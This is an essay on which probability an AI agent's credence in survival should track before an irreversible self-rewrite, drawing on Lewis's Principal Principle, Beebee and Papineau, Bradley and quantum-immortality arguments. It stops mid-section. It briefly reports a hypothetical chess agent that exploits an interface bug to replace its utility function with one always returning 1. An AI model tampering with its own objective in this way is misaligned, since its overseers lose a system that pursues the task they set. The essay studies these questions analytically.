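# Which probabilities should constrain an AI agent's credences before an irreversible self-modification

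## The decision before a rewrite that cannot be undone

A self-modifying agent is a program that can change the code that determines its later actions. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003), for example, is a design for an agent that may rewrite any part of its own source code once it has proved that the change will raise its expected future success. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives a formal model of self-modification. In the usual model an agent's action affects only its environment, but in this one it also names the policy (the rule that leads from the agent's history to its next action) that the agent will follow at the next step. An agent that names its current policy again leaves itself unchanged. The definition also covers accidental changes, such as those to a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages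 its computer.

Some changes to an agent leave nothing that anyone would call the agent. Before making a change that might do this, the agent needs a probability that it will survive. It could use any of several probabilities, and its decision can depend on which one it uses. The work on how to choose between them comes from the philosophy of chance and decision, where most examples involve coins and gamblers.

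### Rewrites with and without a way back

A rewrite is irreversible if it leaves no copy of the earlier agent and nothing outside the agent can rebuild one. When such a rewrite fails, no later agent exists to notice and fix the fault.

Current self-improving systems avoid irreversible rewrites by keeping the old version. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), a coding agent produces modified versions of itself, and the system archives a version only if it compiles and can still edit a codebase. If a modified version is broken, the system loses some computing time but can try again from the version it came from. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets agents rewrite even the procedure that generates their rewrites. It also keeps an archive of earlier versions, and in its main experiments the agents could not alter the mechanism that picks which archived agent to modify next.

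*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how rewrites go wrong, and of how little this matters when they can be undone. The system it describes builds seven variants of the current coding agent, merges compatible changes into one descendant, and runs fixed checks on it, such as whether it compiles and whether its main routine runs. If the descendant fails, the system keeps the parent. In one run of ten generations, the checks rejected the descendant twice. At that run's first accepted step, six of the seven variants solved between 76.7% and 83.3% of a set of programming tasks, and the other solved 3.3%. Without the checks, the final agents averaged 52.0% over three benchmarks, compared with 76.1% with the checks and 62.7% for the starting agent. Although unchecked rewriting made the agent worse, the original still existed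 and anyone could have gone back to it.

Not everyone thinks agents normally have a way to undo a rewrite. In *The Log is the Agent*, Nakajima (2026) complains that an agent on a conventional architecture can change how it works without leaving a faithful record or any means of undoing the change. The paper makes this complaint to introduce Nakajima's own software and does not measure how common the problem is. A fully irreversible rewrite is probably best treated as a limiting case. It could happen to an agent that has room to store only one version of itself, or to one that alters hardware nobody can reach.

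The *successor* is the agent that exists after the rewrite if the rewrite works. *Survival* means that a successor exists and the original agent counts it as its own continuation. The definition includes the agent's own view because running code may not be enough for survival. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its utility function, the function that scores outcomes, with one that always returns 1. The agent's code still runs, but it no longer has any reason to play good chess. Whether the original agent has survived depends on whether it would have counted the changed agent as its continuation.

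### Credence, chance and expected utility

A *credence* is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Two agents with different information can reasonably hold different credences. *Chance* is the objective probability of a single event at a time, and the laws of nature together with the history up to that time fix its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes the two concepts, giving someone's confidence that it will rain in Canberra this week as an example of credence and the decay of a radium atom as an example of chance.

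Chances change as events unfold. David Lewis (1980), in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, illustrates this with a walker who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. At the start, the walker may have a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. After some bad turnings the chance is 26% at 11:30, and after some good ones it is 78% at 11:45. The walker reaches the centre at 11:49, and from then on the chance is 100%, because on Lewis's view the past is no longer chancy. A question about the chance of surviving a rewrite must therefore specify a time. The *decision-time chance* is the chance when the agent chooses.

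Expected utility connects probabilities with choices. A utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Under the standard theory, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the agent should take the act with the highest expected utility. Some rival theories let a risk-averse agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. Such an agent might turn down a gamble that maximises expected utility, but it would still need to know which probabilities to start from.

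### Compiler A or compiler B

Suppose an agent is about to compile new source code and overwrite the only copy of itself with the result. Earlier, a random process gave it one of two compilers, A or B, each with probability 0.5. The rewrite has a 0.8 chance of succeeding under A and a 0.2 chance under B. A successful rewrite produces a successor that the agent accepts as its continuation, while a failed one leaves no agent. The agent values keeping the old code at 60, a successful rewrite at 100 and a failed one at 0.

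If p is the probability of survival, given that the agent rewrites, then

EU(rewrite) = 100p + 0(1 − p) = 100p

and keeping the old code is worth 60 for certain. Rewriting pays only if p exceeds 0.6.

Utilities have no natural zero and only the comparisons between them matter, so giving failure a value of 0 doesn't mean the agent is indifferent to it. Adding 40 to all three values would leave the threshold unchanged. The threshold is the gap between keeping and failing divided by the gap between succeeding and failing, which is 60/100 here. The choice of probability is decisive because the agent has no backup. With one, a failed rewrite might only delay the agent briefly while it restored the old code. Failure might then have a value of 58, and the threshold would drop to 2/42, or just under 0.05. Even compiler B would meet that threshold, and most of the disagreement about probabilities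 would no longer matter.

The example borrows its structure from a case in Beebee and Papineau's *Probability as a Guide to Life* (1997). In their case, a radioactive source determines whether a machine makes device A or device B, each with probability 0.5. Device A prints "heads" with chance 0.8 and device B with chance 0.2, and a gambler has to bet on the printout without knowing which device was made. Beebee and Papineau consider only bets whose outcome does not depend on whether the gambler accepts, which lets them set aside the dispute over whether an act should count for what it causes or for what it is evidence of. In the rewrite, the agent's decision has no influence on which compiler it received, but it does affect survival, since an agent that keeps its old code is certain to survive. So p always means the probability of survival on the supposition that the agent goes ahead.

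For the candidates for p to have different values, the example needs a stronger stipulation, that success depends on something physically random, such as a reading from a quantum device during the rewrite. Beebee and Papineau point out that if determinism were true, every chance would be 0 or 1. An ordinary compiler behaves very nearly like a deterministic process, so once the source code is in place, a real rewrite would usually have a chance of success close to 0 or 1, whether or not anyone knew which.

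| Probability of survival if the agent rewrites | Value | Expected utility of rewriting | Choice (keeping is worth 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-time chance, compiler A | 0.8 | 80 | Rewrite |
| Decision-time chance, compiler B | 0.2 | 20 | Keep |
| Not conditioned on which compiler the agent has | 0.5 | 50 | Keep |
| Relative to the knowledge of an agent that cannot tell which it has | 0.5 | 50 | Keep |
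| Conditioned on survival | 1 | 100 | Rewrite |
| Credence of the successor | 1 | 100 | Rewrite |

The figure of 0.5 is an average over the compilers: (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.2). It was also the chance of survival before the random process ran. The two rows that show 0.5 give different probabilities that happen to be equal. If the agent found a label identifying its compiler as A, the probability relative to its knowledge would rise to 0.8, but the probability that doesn't take the compiler into account would remain 0.5.

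The figure of 1 follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of X given Y is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of Y. If X and Y are both survival, the result is 1, provided that survival was possible. *Renormalisation*, which means dropping the outcomes without a successor and rescaling the rest until they sum to 1, gives the same result. With compiler B, it turns 0.2 into 0.2/0.2. The original probability does not affect the result, so even if compiler B gave the agent a one-in-a-million chance of survival, an agent that acted on the renormalised probability would still compare 100 with 60 and go ahead, without counting the value it placed on failure.

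The successor also assigns a probability of 1, but because it finds itself running and infers that the rewrite worked. It can hold that credence only if it exists, whereas anyone can calculate a probability conditioned on survival at any time, including an agent that is about to fail.

Behaviour alone would not always reveal which probability an agent was using. Given compiler A, an agent that rewrites might be using either the decision-time chance or its successor's certainty, and only an agent using 0.5 would keep the old code. Given compiler B, an agent using either the decision-time chance or the average would keep the old code.

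### Two questions about the agent's credence

Expected utility theory does not settle which row the agent should use, because it takes credences as given. Beebee and Papineau illustrate this with Betty, who has normal beliefs about coins except that her credence in heads is always 0.9. She is consistent when she bets large sums against small ones, since each bet maximises expected utility by her own credences, but something is wrong with the credences themselves. Similarly, an agent with compiler B and a credence of 0.9 in survival would compute an expected utility of 90 and overwrite itself without making an arithmetic error.

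When we ask which probability should constrain the agent's credence before it rewrites anything, "should" has a practical sense. Beebee and Papineau ask which credences are right to act on, given what the agent wants, and they allow that the agent may be unable to find out. For example, giving up smoking is the right course for someone who wants to avoid cancer, even if they have never heard of the link. So we cannot rule out the decision-time chance merely because the agent does not know its compiler. David Lewis's Principal Principle ties credence to known chances, whereas Beebee and Papineau's relative principle ties it to the probability relative to what the agent knows.

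The other question is whether the successor's later certainty gives the agent a reason for anything before the rewrite. Once the rewrite has worked, a credence of 1 in survival is clearly correct, and on Lewis's account the chance is by then 1 as well. The question matters because an agent whose rewrite fails never learns of it, whereas in Betty's bets a gambler who loses is still there to see the coin come up tails. Every credence about the outcome that the agent or its successor will hold afterwards is therefore 1. It might follow that the agent should already be certain, or something much weaker, or nothing at all. For example, an agent that leaves notes for its successor can reasonably write them on the assumption that the rewrite worked, because nobody will read them otherwise, but betting its existence on that assumption is very different.

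Both questions go back to Papineau's *Why You Don't Want to Get in the Box with Schrödinger's Cat* (2003), which is about a person and does not discuss artificial agents. Someone invites you to spend an hour in a box with the cat. The box will fill with poison if a radioactive atom decays, which has a probability of 50%, and there is some penalty for refusing. Papineau was replying to the philosopher Peter J. Lewis (not David Lewis), who had argued that the "many minds" interpretation of quantum mechanics implies that you should accept. On this interpretation, an observer of a chancy event normally evolves into several successors on different branches of reality, each of whom sees one of the outcomes, so a surviving successor of the person in the box is sure to exist on some branch. But if a program rewrites itself and only one outcome of the rewrite ever happens, an agent that goes ahead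 with compiler B has a 0.8 chance of leaving no successor anywhere.

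## Which objective probability a credence should match

If an agent knows that it has compiler B, and that a rewrite with compiler B has a 0.2 chance of working, its credence in surviving the rewrite should presumably be 0.2. David Lewis's Principal Principle generalises this. The case is harder if the agent doesn't know which compiler it has, because the chance at the moment of decision is either 0.8 or 0.2, but the agent can only work out a figure of 0.5.

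### The Principal Principle

Lewis begins with a credence function C that would be reasonable for someone who had not yet learned anything. Let A be an outcome, and let X be the proposition that the chance of A at time t is x. Let E be any other evidence that is compatible with X and *admissible* at t. The Principal Principle is

C(A | X & E) = x

An agent that is sure of its chance of surviving should have a credence in surviving equal to that chance, unless it has inadmissible evidence.

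Evidence is admissible if it bears on the outcome only by bearing on the chance. Lewis gives no exact definition, but he names two kinds of evidence that normally qualify: facts about history up to t, and facts about how chances depend on history, such as the fact that compiler B gives a rewrite a 0.2 chance. Suppose you are certain that a coin is fair although it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. You are probably being stubborn, but while you remain certain, your credence in heads on the next toss should be 50%, because the record matters only as evidence about the chance. Once the coin has landed and a reliable witness tells you it was heads, your credence should be close to 100%, even though the chance just before the toss was 50%. The witness's report is inadmissible because it is evidence about the outcome itself, not just about the chance.

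Whether evidence is admissible depends on the time. When Lewis's walker enters the labyrinth at 11:00, the news that the chance of success will have dropped to 26% by 11:30 is inadmissible, because it reveals bad luck at the forks in between. Information that the chance would be 26% if the walker reached a certain spot is admissible. Similarly, before the random process assigns a compiler, the agent can know what compiler B would do to its chances and still have a credence of 0.5 in surviving a later rewrite, but a tip that it will get compiler B would be inadmissible. After the assignment, the same fact is history and therefore admissible, but by then the chance is 0.2 anyway.

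An agent that is unsure of the chance should average the possible chances, weighting each by its credence in it. In Lewis's example, someone has credences of 27%, 22% and 51% that a coin's chance of heads is 50%, 35% and 80% respectively, so their credence in heads should be 62%. For the agent with an unknown compiler, the average is again 0.5 if its credence in each compiler is 0.5. Lewis can explain why its credence in each should be 0.5, because t may be a time in the past. The agent knows that each compiler had a chance of 0.5 before the random process ran, and it has learned nothing since about which one it received.

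### Three principles for acting on probabilities

The Principal Principle is mainly a rule about what to believe on given evidence. On the practical question of which credences to act on, Beebee and Papineau start with the most demanding answer, the *perfect principle*, on which the right credence is 1 in whatever is going to happen and 0 in everything else. Under this principle, an agent should be certain of the actual outcome of its rewrite, whether that is success or failure. (Renormalisation, by contrast, would make the agent certain of survival in either case.) But in a chancy world nothing fixes the outcome before the agent decides, so even an agent that knew every law and every present fact could not follow the perfect principle.

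Under the more modest *single-case principle*, the right credence is the chance at the time of the decision, which is 0.8 for an agent with compiler A and 0.2 for an agent with compiler B. Beebee and Papineau suspect that many people hold this view, although they could not find it stated plainly in the literature. It is attractive because an agent that followed it would always choose the act with the highest expected utility, calculated from the actual chances.

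They reject this too, in favour of the *relative principle*, on which the right credence is the probability of the outcome relative to the agent's knowledge of the set-up. In their first example, a gambler called Alma tosses a fair coin, covers it with her hand and offers you a bet in which you win £2 if it shows heads and lose £1 if it shows tails. The chance of heads is already 0 or 1, but you haven't looked, so you should act on a probability of 0.5 and accept the bet, for an expected gain of 50p. They treat the machine that makes devices A and B the same way. If you can't tell which device you have, you should bet using a probability of 0.5.

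A probability that depends on what an agent knows can still be objective. Beebee and Papineau define it through probabilistic laws, which are general truths of the form "the probability of a D being an O is p". For example, a coin that has been tossed and covered has a probability of 0.5 of showing heads, whatever anyone believes. The agent's knowledge only determines which of these laws applies to its decision. The decision-time chance is a special case in which the description D is so complete that further facts would not change the probability. The single-case and relative principles therefore agree for an agent that knows everything relevant.

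### Reasons for preferring the relative principle

An ignorant agent that follows the relative principle can choose the act that is worse by the actual chances. Someone who accepts Alma's bet on a device that happens to be a B has an expected loss of 40p. The agent that has compiler A but doesn't know it keeps its old code, worth 60, when a rewrite would have been worth 80.

Beebee and Papineau reply by comparing you with Dorinda, who gets the same bet from Alma on a device that she *knows* has a 0.5 chance of printing heads. Your device came from the machine and has either a 0.8 or a 0.2 chance of printing heads. They see no reason why you should want to swap bets with her, and if her choice is a good one, so is yours. Your device may be a B, but Dorinda's may print tails, and nobody thinks that makes her bet a bad one.

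This argument is persuasive, but it comes close to assuming its conclusion. They first say that the two gamblers will make money equally fast, then withdraw the remark because a good bet can lose over any finite number of rounds. An agent that can overwrite itself only once could not have appealed to the long run anyway. Their remaining claim is that the two are equally likely to win in the sense of probability that matters to choice, which a defender of the single-case principle would dispute. The two positions also differ in that Dorinda already knows all there is to know about her chances, whereas you might be able to find out more about yours.

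Their argument from accumulating evidence is stronger. Suppose the agent can try out its compiler on disposable programs, and each trial succeeds with the same chance as the rewrite would, independently of the others. Two trials succeed. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that the agent has compiler A rises from 1/2 to 16/17, and the probability of surviving a rewrite becomes

(16/17 × 0.8) + (1/17 × 0.2) = 13/17, or about 0.76

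In the original version, the gambler bets on the next result from a device of unknown type that has printed heads twice. In the agent's case, the figure of 13/17 is above the threshold of 0.6, so the agent should now rewrite. But 13/17 has never been the chance of surviving the rewrite, which was 0.5 before the random process ran and has been 0.8 or 0.2 since. So it won't help to modify the single-case principle to let the agent use the chance from before the facts it doesn't know were settled.

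Beebee and Papineau acknowledge that Lewis can still reach 13/17. He would take the 0.5 from the earlier chance and then conditionalise on the two successful trials, replacing each probability with its probability given the new evidence. They see an advantage in getting the same result from a single principle, because philosophers have struggled to justify conditionalisation as a separate rule. Which method the agent uses makes no practical difference.

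Another way to rescue the single-case principle is to treat 0.5 as the agent's best estimate of the chance, as Wesley Salmon did. Beebee and Papineau object that 0.5 is a strange estimate for a number that is certainly 0.8 or 0.2. That objection alone seems weak, since an estimate can be an average, as 3.5 is for the roll of a die. But they add that the weights in the average are themselves probabilities relative to what the agent knows. Salmon would have to explain why the agent should trust those probabilities, so he has not reduced the relative principle to the single-case one.

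### The probability at the time of decision

In his 2003 paper on Schrödinger's cat, Papineau gives an answer that sounds like the single-case principle. Peter J. Lewis thinks a person invited into the box should be certain of emerging unharmed. Papineau thinks their credence should be 50%, the objective probability relative to their branch of reality when they decide.

We can't tell from the box example whether the 2003 answer agrees with the 1997 one, because the person knows how the box works, so the decision-time chance and the knowledge-relative probability are both 50%. The two probabilities differ in the compiler example, where the random process has already run and the agent's branch contains one particular compiler. On a literal reading of the 2003 answer, the agent should have a credence of 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the compiler, even if it can't tell which one it has. On the 1997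 answer, its credence should be 0.5.

Papineau does not mention changing his mind, and a footnote to the later passage refers readers to the earlier paper. He probably meant only to choose between a probability from before the act and one from after it, and had no need to say how much the person knew. If so, the two answers are compatible, and the agent should use the probability at the time of decision, relative to what it knows then. The agent is not certain of survival on either reading. An agent with compiler B keeps its old code on both readings, and the choice of reading changes what an agent does only if it has compiler A without knowing it.

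### Chance conditional on the evidence

Arntzenius and Meacham have developed a version of the Principal Principle that brings the agent's evidence into the chance itself. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, states it as follows:

Cr(H | E & ch(H | E) = p) = p

Here Cr is the agent's credence before it has any evidence, H is the outcome, E is the evidence and ch(H | E) is the chance of H conditional on E. This version needs no exception for inadmissible evidence. If E includes the news that the coin landed heads, then the chance of heads conditional on E is 1, and so is the credence. (Thomas goes on to revise the formula for agents that are unsure who or when they are, which matters for what a survivor can infer.)

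We can use the formula to relate chances at different times. Let E contain the whole history of the world up to the moment of decision, together with the facts about how chances depend on history. Suppose the chance of survival conditional on E was p at some earlier time and is q now. An agent that knew E could deduce both p and q. If we apply the formula to the earlier chances, the agent's credence in survival should be p, and if we apply it to the present chances, it should be q. The agent can have only one credence in survival on the same evidence, so p = q.

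Everything in E is settled by now and has a present chance of 1, so conditioning on it changes nothing and q is simply the decision-time chance. At the earlier time, the only part of E still open was what would happen in between, which we can call I. Therefore

ch(H) now = ch(H | I) earlier

Lewis proves the same result from his own version of the principle. The proof assumes that how chances depend on history is not itself a matter of chance, which is false on some theories of chance.

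For the two compilers, the chances before the random process ran were as follows, supposing that the agent would later rewrite itself.

| | Rewrite works | Rewrite fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Compiler B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The chance of survival was 0.5. Conditioning on compiler A gives 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and conditioning on compiler B gives 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. These are the two possible chances of survival at decision time.

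So the dispute between using the decision-time chance and using the probability that leaves out the compiler is about whether to include one fact. Under the formula, the agent should include that fact if it knows it. An agent that has read the label "B" and still uses 0.5 is ignoring evidence, although an agent that fixes its successors' rules before the assignment may have reason to use the earlier figure. An agent that has not read the label should use 0.5. A defender of the single-case principle could object that this agent would do better to act on the actual chance. It would, but it would do better still to act on the outcome, and Beebee and Papineau's opponents have already given up that perfect principle.

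An agent may not even know the chance of survival conditional on its evidence. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference*, a blog post on a closely related principle of Isaac Levi's, gives the natural rule, which is to use the expected value of that chance. To calculate it, the agent needs credences about what the chance might be, and neither the Principal Principle nor Levi's principle supplies them.

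It is easy to confuse chances at different times. In *Chance as a Guide to Life*, Richard Bradley criticises Lewis's notion of admissibility with the case of a patient who has a 95% chance of surviving an operation, but only a 50% chance conditional on being disposed to an allergic reaction to one of the drugs. The disposition is a fact about the past, so it seems admissible on Lewis's account, and a patient who learned of it should apparently stay at 95%. Bradley thinks the answer is 50%, and he is surely right. But Lewis can reply that if the patient already has the disposition, it is part of the history that fixes the present chance, so the present chance was never 95%. That figure is the chance before the patient acquired the disposition, or describes patients in general. Likewise, if an agent already has compiler B, the present chance doesn't fall from 0.5 to 0.2 when the agent reads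 the label.

### Averaging over the agent's own actions

"Unconditional" can also mean that a probability leaves out what the agent is going to do. Suppose that an agent with an unknown compiler rewrites itself with probability 0.4, and that keeping the old code is safe. Its overall probability of survival is

(0.4 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 1) = 0.8

This figure, which equals the chance under compiler A only by coincidence, is useful for predicting whether the agent will still exist tomorrow. But it is the wrong figure for judging the rewrite, which succeeds half the time. An agent that multiplied 100 by 0.8 would value rewriting at 80 and overwrite itself, when the correct value is 50.

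The agent's overall probability of survival also depends on how likely it is to rewrite itself. If it had only a 0.1 probability of doing so, the figure would be 0.95, and rewriting would look even better because the agent was unlikely to do it. As the agent became more determined to rewrite itself, the figure would fall towards 0.5, and the agent would have to change its mind.

A principle that Bradley calls *Choice from Chance* avoids this mistake. If two acts can each lead to the same good outcome or the same bad one, and you know the chance of the good outcome conditional on each act, then you should choose the act for which that chance is higher. The principle doesn't depend on the chance that you will perform either act, and Bradley allows that acts may have no such chances. Another paper, *Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence*, gives the example of someone buying shellfish, who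 may want to know the chance of food poisoning from oysters given that it is January without supposing that its being January has a chance.

An agent that cared only about survival could decide using Choice from Chance alone. Its chance of surviving, conditional on keeping the old code, is 1, so it would never rewrite unless the rewrite was perfectly safe. The agent in the example has three possible outcomes, worth 100, 60 and 0. Bradley shows that Choice from Chance, with some weak assumptions about rational choice, implies a rule for such cases called stochastic dominance, which says to prefer an act if, for every possible outcome, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least that good, and for some outcome a higher chance. Neither act dominates here, because rewriting gives a higher chance of an outcome worth 100, while keeping the old code gives a higher chance of one worth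 at least 60. The agent therefore has to weigh the utilities as well, which is where the threshold of 0.6 comes from.

Lewis thought that chance guides action by way of belief. The greater the chance that a lottery ticket will win, the greater your credence should be that it will win, and so the more you should want it. Bradley instead derives a version of the Principal Principle from a principle about choice, Choice from Chance. Suppose two bets offer the same prize, each on a different event. Choice from Chance requires you to prefer the bet on the event with the higher known chance. If you also choose by expected utility, you prefer the bet on the event in which you have the higher credence. So your credences must rank events in the same order as the known chances, and given a rich enough range of events to compare, they must equal those chances. Bradley argues that the reverse derivation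 fails because a principle about belief cannot establish that the act that would be the best news is also the best act to perform.

This supports treating the question as a practical one, as Beebee and Papineau do. But it does not favour the decision-time chance over the knowledge-relative probability, because Choice from Chance applies only when the agent knows the chances. An agent that can't tell whether it has compiler A or B needs a further principle.

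Arif Ahmed put a counterexample to Bradley. Armour raises your chance of surviving a battle, but an oracle that is never wrong tells you that you will either survive without armour or die wearing it. It seems you should leave the armour behind, despite the chances. Bradley answers that if you are certain of what the oracle says, you can't also believe that you have some chance of surviving in armour, so Choice from Chance gives the right advice. He relies on the general condition that nobody should be certain of something while thinking that its present chance is below 1. An agent that accepts this condition could not know that its rewrite had a 0.2 chance of working and also be certain that it would work.

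### Deterministic software

Without the physically random event in the example, the chance that a rewrite will work is already at or near 0 or 1. Under the single-case principle, the agent's credence should then be at or near the same value, but an agent that can't tell whether that value is 0 or 1 can't use the principle to set its credence.

Beebee and Papineau discuss a similar problem for gamblers. Elspeth is rightly convinced that determinism is true. She has tossed many coins of one make and has overwhelming evidence for a law that gives them a 0.9 probability of landing heads. Her credence in heads on the next toss should clearly be 0.9. The Principal Principle requires her to average the two possible chances, 1 and 0, weighted by her credence in each. That average equals her credence that the chance of heads is 1, which the principle doesn't determine. The relative principle gives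 her 0.9 directly.

Lewis suggested that determinists might use "counterfeit chances", which are credences that no feasible investigation would shift. He had doubts about them because their values depend on how finely someone divides the possibilities. Beebee and Papineau think this dependence is harmless because the right probability always depends on a description. As Thomas points out, the conditional formula also allows chances between 0 and 1 in a deterministic world. The chance of heads may be 0.5 conditional on a rough description of the toss, and 0 or 1 conditional on the position of every particle.

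This treatment of coins only partly applies to software. A gambler lacks facts about the coin, such as how fast it is spinning. An agent that is about to compile its own source code may have all of the code and the compiler in memory and lack only the result of the computation. Relative to a complete description of a deterministic program and the machine that runs it, the probability of success is 0 or 1, so the relative principle, too, would give this agent a credence of 0 or 1. Beebee and Papineau assume that credences obey the probability calculus, which implies certainty about whatever follows logically from what one knows. This idealisation, which they say doesn't affect their argument, matters a great deal for software. A real agent would have to describe its rewrite less precisely than it could, for example as a change of a certain size that has passed certain tests, and base its credence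 on the success rate of such changes.

### Choosing the description

Any rough description of an event leads to the reference-class problem, because the event belongs to many classes and the rate of success usually differs between them. In one run, the checks used by Ren and colleagues accepted eight of ten modified agents, so another agent of that design might put its probability of passing at 0.8. But it might also know that its next change affects an unusually large part of its code, and the rate for large changes could be much lower.

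Under Beebee and Papineau's principle, the agent can't choose the reference class, because the relevant description is everything it knows about the set-up, including how the option arose. If Alma offers generous odds against heads, you need the probability of heads given that someone is offering those odds, which may be lower than 0.5 if people like Alma have ways of cheating. For the same reason, an agent should not treat a rewrite from a stranger like one it designed itself.

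Sometimes no probabilistic law fits what the agent knows. Their example is a black box about which you know only that it makes coins. There is no general truth about coins from such boxes, so they accept that no credence in heads is objectively correct. This is a large concession for self-modification, because an agent that knows a lot about a new and unusual rewrite will rarely find a law that covers everything it knows, and the relative principle then places no constraint on its credence. The decision-time chance has no such gaps, because it takes account of every relevant fact, but the agent can seldom discover it.

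*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) responds to a proposal to treat probabilities for individual cases as credences rather than propensities, which are physical tendencies to produce an outcome. It points out that the proposal still leaves open which objective considerations should constrain the credences. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) identifies a practical obstacle. In an ideal reference class, no way of subdividing the data would change the probability, but nobody can verify this for every possible subdivision with finite data and computation. Statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but they do not solve it for a single case, such as an agent facing one irreversible rewrite.

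### Reading the label first

If the agent can find out which compiler it has before deciding, it should usually do so. Without looking, its best option is to keep the old code, worth 60. If it looks, there is a probability of 0.5 that it finds compiler A and rewrites, which is worth 80, and a probability of 0.5 that it finds compiler B and keeps the old code:

EU(look first) = (0.5 × 80) + (0.5 × 60) = 70

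So the agent should be willing to give up as much as 10 units of utility to read the label. If the agent acted on the renormalised probability of 1, reading the label would have no value, because the agent would rewrite itself regardless of the label's contents.

Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good each proved that if getting information has no downside and might change your choice, you can expect to do better by getting it before you choose. This is because you lose nothing if the information leaves your choice unchanged, and you switch only if it makes the other act better.

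Beebee and Papineau use the result to defend the relative principle. Everyone agrees that it is better to act on the actual chances if you can discover them, but this does not show that the single-case principle is the basic one, because the calculation that explains *why* it is better uses knowledge-relative probabilities. The two weights of 0.5 above are not chances at the time of decision, because the random process has already run and the chance that the label reads "A" is now 0 or 1. Someone who took it as a basic fact that acting on the actual chances is better would still need another probability to decide how much the agent should give up to discover them, since the agent decides this while still ignorant. This seems to be the best argument for the relative principle.

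Information can also mislead. Suppose that the agent can't read the label, but can run one trial compilation. The trial succeeds with probability 0.5, and a success raises the probability of surviving a rewrite to 0.68, which is enough to go ahead. After a failure the probability is 0.32, and the agent keeps its old code. The trial is therefore worth running:

EU(trial first) = (0.5 × 68) + (0.5 × 60) = 64

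But if the agent has compiler B, there is a 0.2 chance that the trial will succeed by luck and lead the agent to make a rewrite worth only 20. By the actual chances, running the trial is then worth (0.2 × 20) + (0.8 × 60) = 52, which is less than the 60 the agent would get by keeping its old code without a trial. Beebee and Papineau accept consequences like this because an agent that doesn't know which compiler it has can't base its choice on that fact.

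They also observe that the best policy is to wait for the outcome itself, if you can keep your options open. A gambler who could wait to bet until Alma lifted her hand would never lose. The agent can't do this, because the rewrite has no outcome until the agent has given up its old code.

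## The argument for carrying the survivor's certainty back to the decision

An agent that knows it has compiler B should have a credence of 0.2 in surviving a rewrite, under both the single-case principle and the relative principle. Peter J. Lewis (2000), in *What is it like to be Schrodinger's cat?*, gave an argument that would raise that credence to 1. It concerns a person in a box with Schrödinger's cat and assumes the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics or its "many minds" variant. Lewis thought the conclusion absurd and meant the argument as an objection to those interpretations. But if one of them is true and the argument is sound, an agent whose rewrite depends on a quantum event could apply it to its own survival.

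### Branches and their weights

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system with a wave function, which can combine several outcomes, such as an atom decaying and not decaying. In textbook accounts, a measurement makes the wave function collapse at random to one of these outcomes. Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that it never collapses. In the many-worlds interpretation, which grew out of his proposal, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each on its own branch of reality, and the wave function as a whole evolves deterministically.

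Each branch has an amplitude, and the square of the amplitude's size is the *branch weight*. Suppose that a reading from a quantum device settles whether a rewrite with compiler B works. After the reading, the wave function is

√0.2 × (successor) + √0.8 × (no successor)

so the branch with a successor has a weight of 0.2 and the branch without one has a weight of 0.8. (There would really be a great many branches of each kind, and these are their total weights.) In textbook quantum mechanics the same squares are the chances of the two outcomes, by a rule that physicists call the Born rule. If both outcomes happen, a weight can't be the chance that one happens instead of the other. Everettians, as philosophers call supporters of the interpretation, nevertheless say that agents should treat weights as other people treat chances.

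### Rescaling over the survivors

Peter Lewis accepts the usual weights in most cases. Suppose you stay outside the box and bet on whether the cat will live. One of your successors will see a living cat and another a dead one, and Papineau reports that Peter Lewis would have you bet only if the odds are better than evens. If you get into the box, your only successor is on the branch where the atom doesn't decay. In a passage Papineau quotes, Peter Lewis says the relevant probabilities then cover only the outcomes for which you have successors, and you have to renormalise them to sum to 1.

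The step takes the weight wᵢ of each outcome that leaves a successor, and divides it by W, the total weight of all such outcomes:

P(i) = wᵢ / W

For the person in the box, this gives 0.5/0.5 = 1. The same renormalisation turns compiler B's 0.2 into 1. Branching adds a reason to renormalise, because a successor is certain to exist somewhere.

Peter Lewis sees no conflict between the 50% and 100% figures, since he takes both to be subjective probabilities relative to a particular observer. Ćirković's *Is Quantum Suicide Painless?* illustrates this with an experimenter, Hugh, and a revolver that fires or clicks depending on the spin of a particle. When Hugh points it at his own head, he can apparently be certain of hearing a click, while his assistant should assign a probability of 0.5 to a shot. Similarly, an agent with compiler B and the operator watching it could agree about every physical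 fact and still have credences of 1 and 0.2 that the rewrite will work.

Philosophers call such an experiment *quantum suicide*. *Quantum immortality* is the claim that the subject should expect to survive it however often it is repeated. *Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic* (2020) follows Peter Lewis and imagines a quantum gun that resets after each trial, so that m trials produce 2ᵐ worlds, only one of which has a living observer. It leaves the other worlds out of the calculation, so the subjective probability of survival stays at 1. After ten successive rewrites with compiler B, the branches with a successor would have a total weight of 0.2¹⁰, or about one ten-millionth, but an agent that rescaled would have been certain of surviving all ten.

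### Expecting to be dead

David Lewis reached the same conclusion by asking what someone in the box should expect to experience. He made the argument in a June 2001 lecture, *How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?*, which was published in 2004, after his death. As the University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction* summarises his reasoning, there is no such thing as the experience of being dead, so the cat shouldn't expect it. The cat should ignore the branches on which it dies and base its expectations on the others, so it should be confident of surviving.

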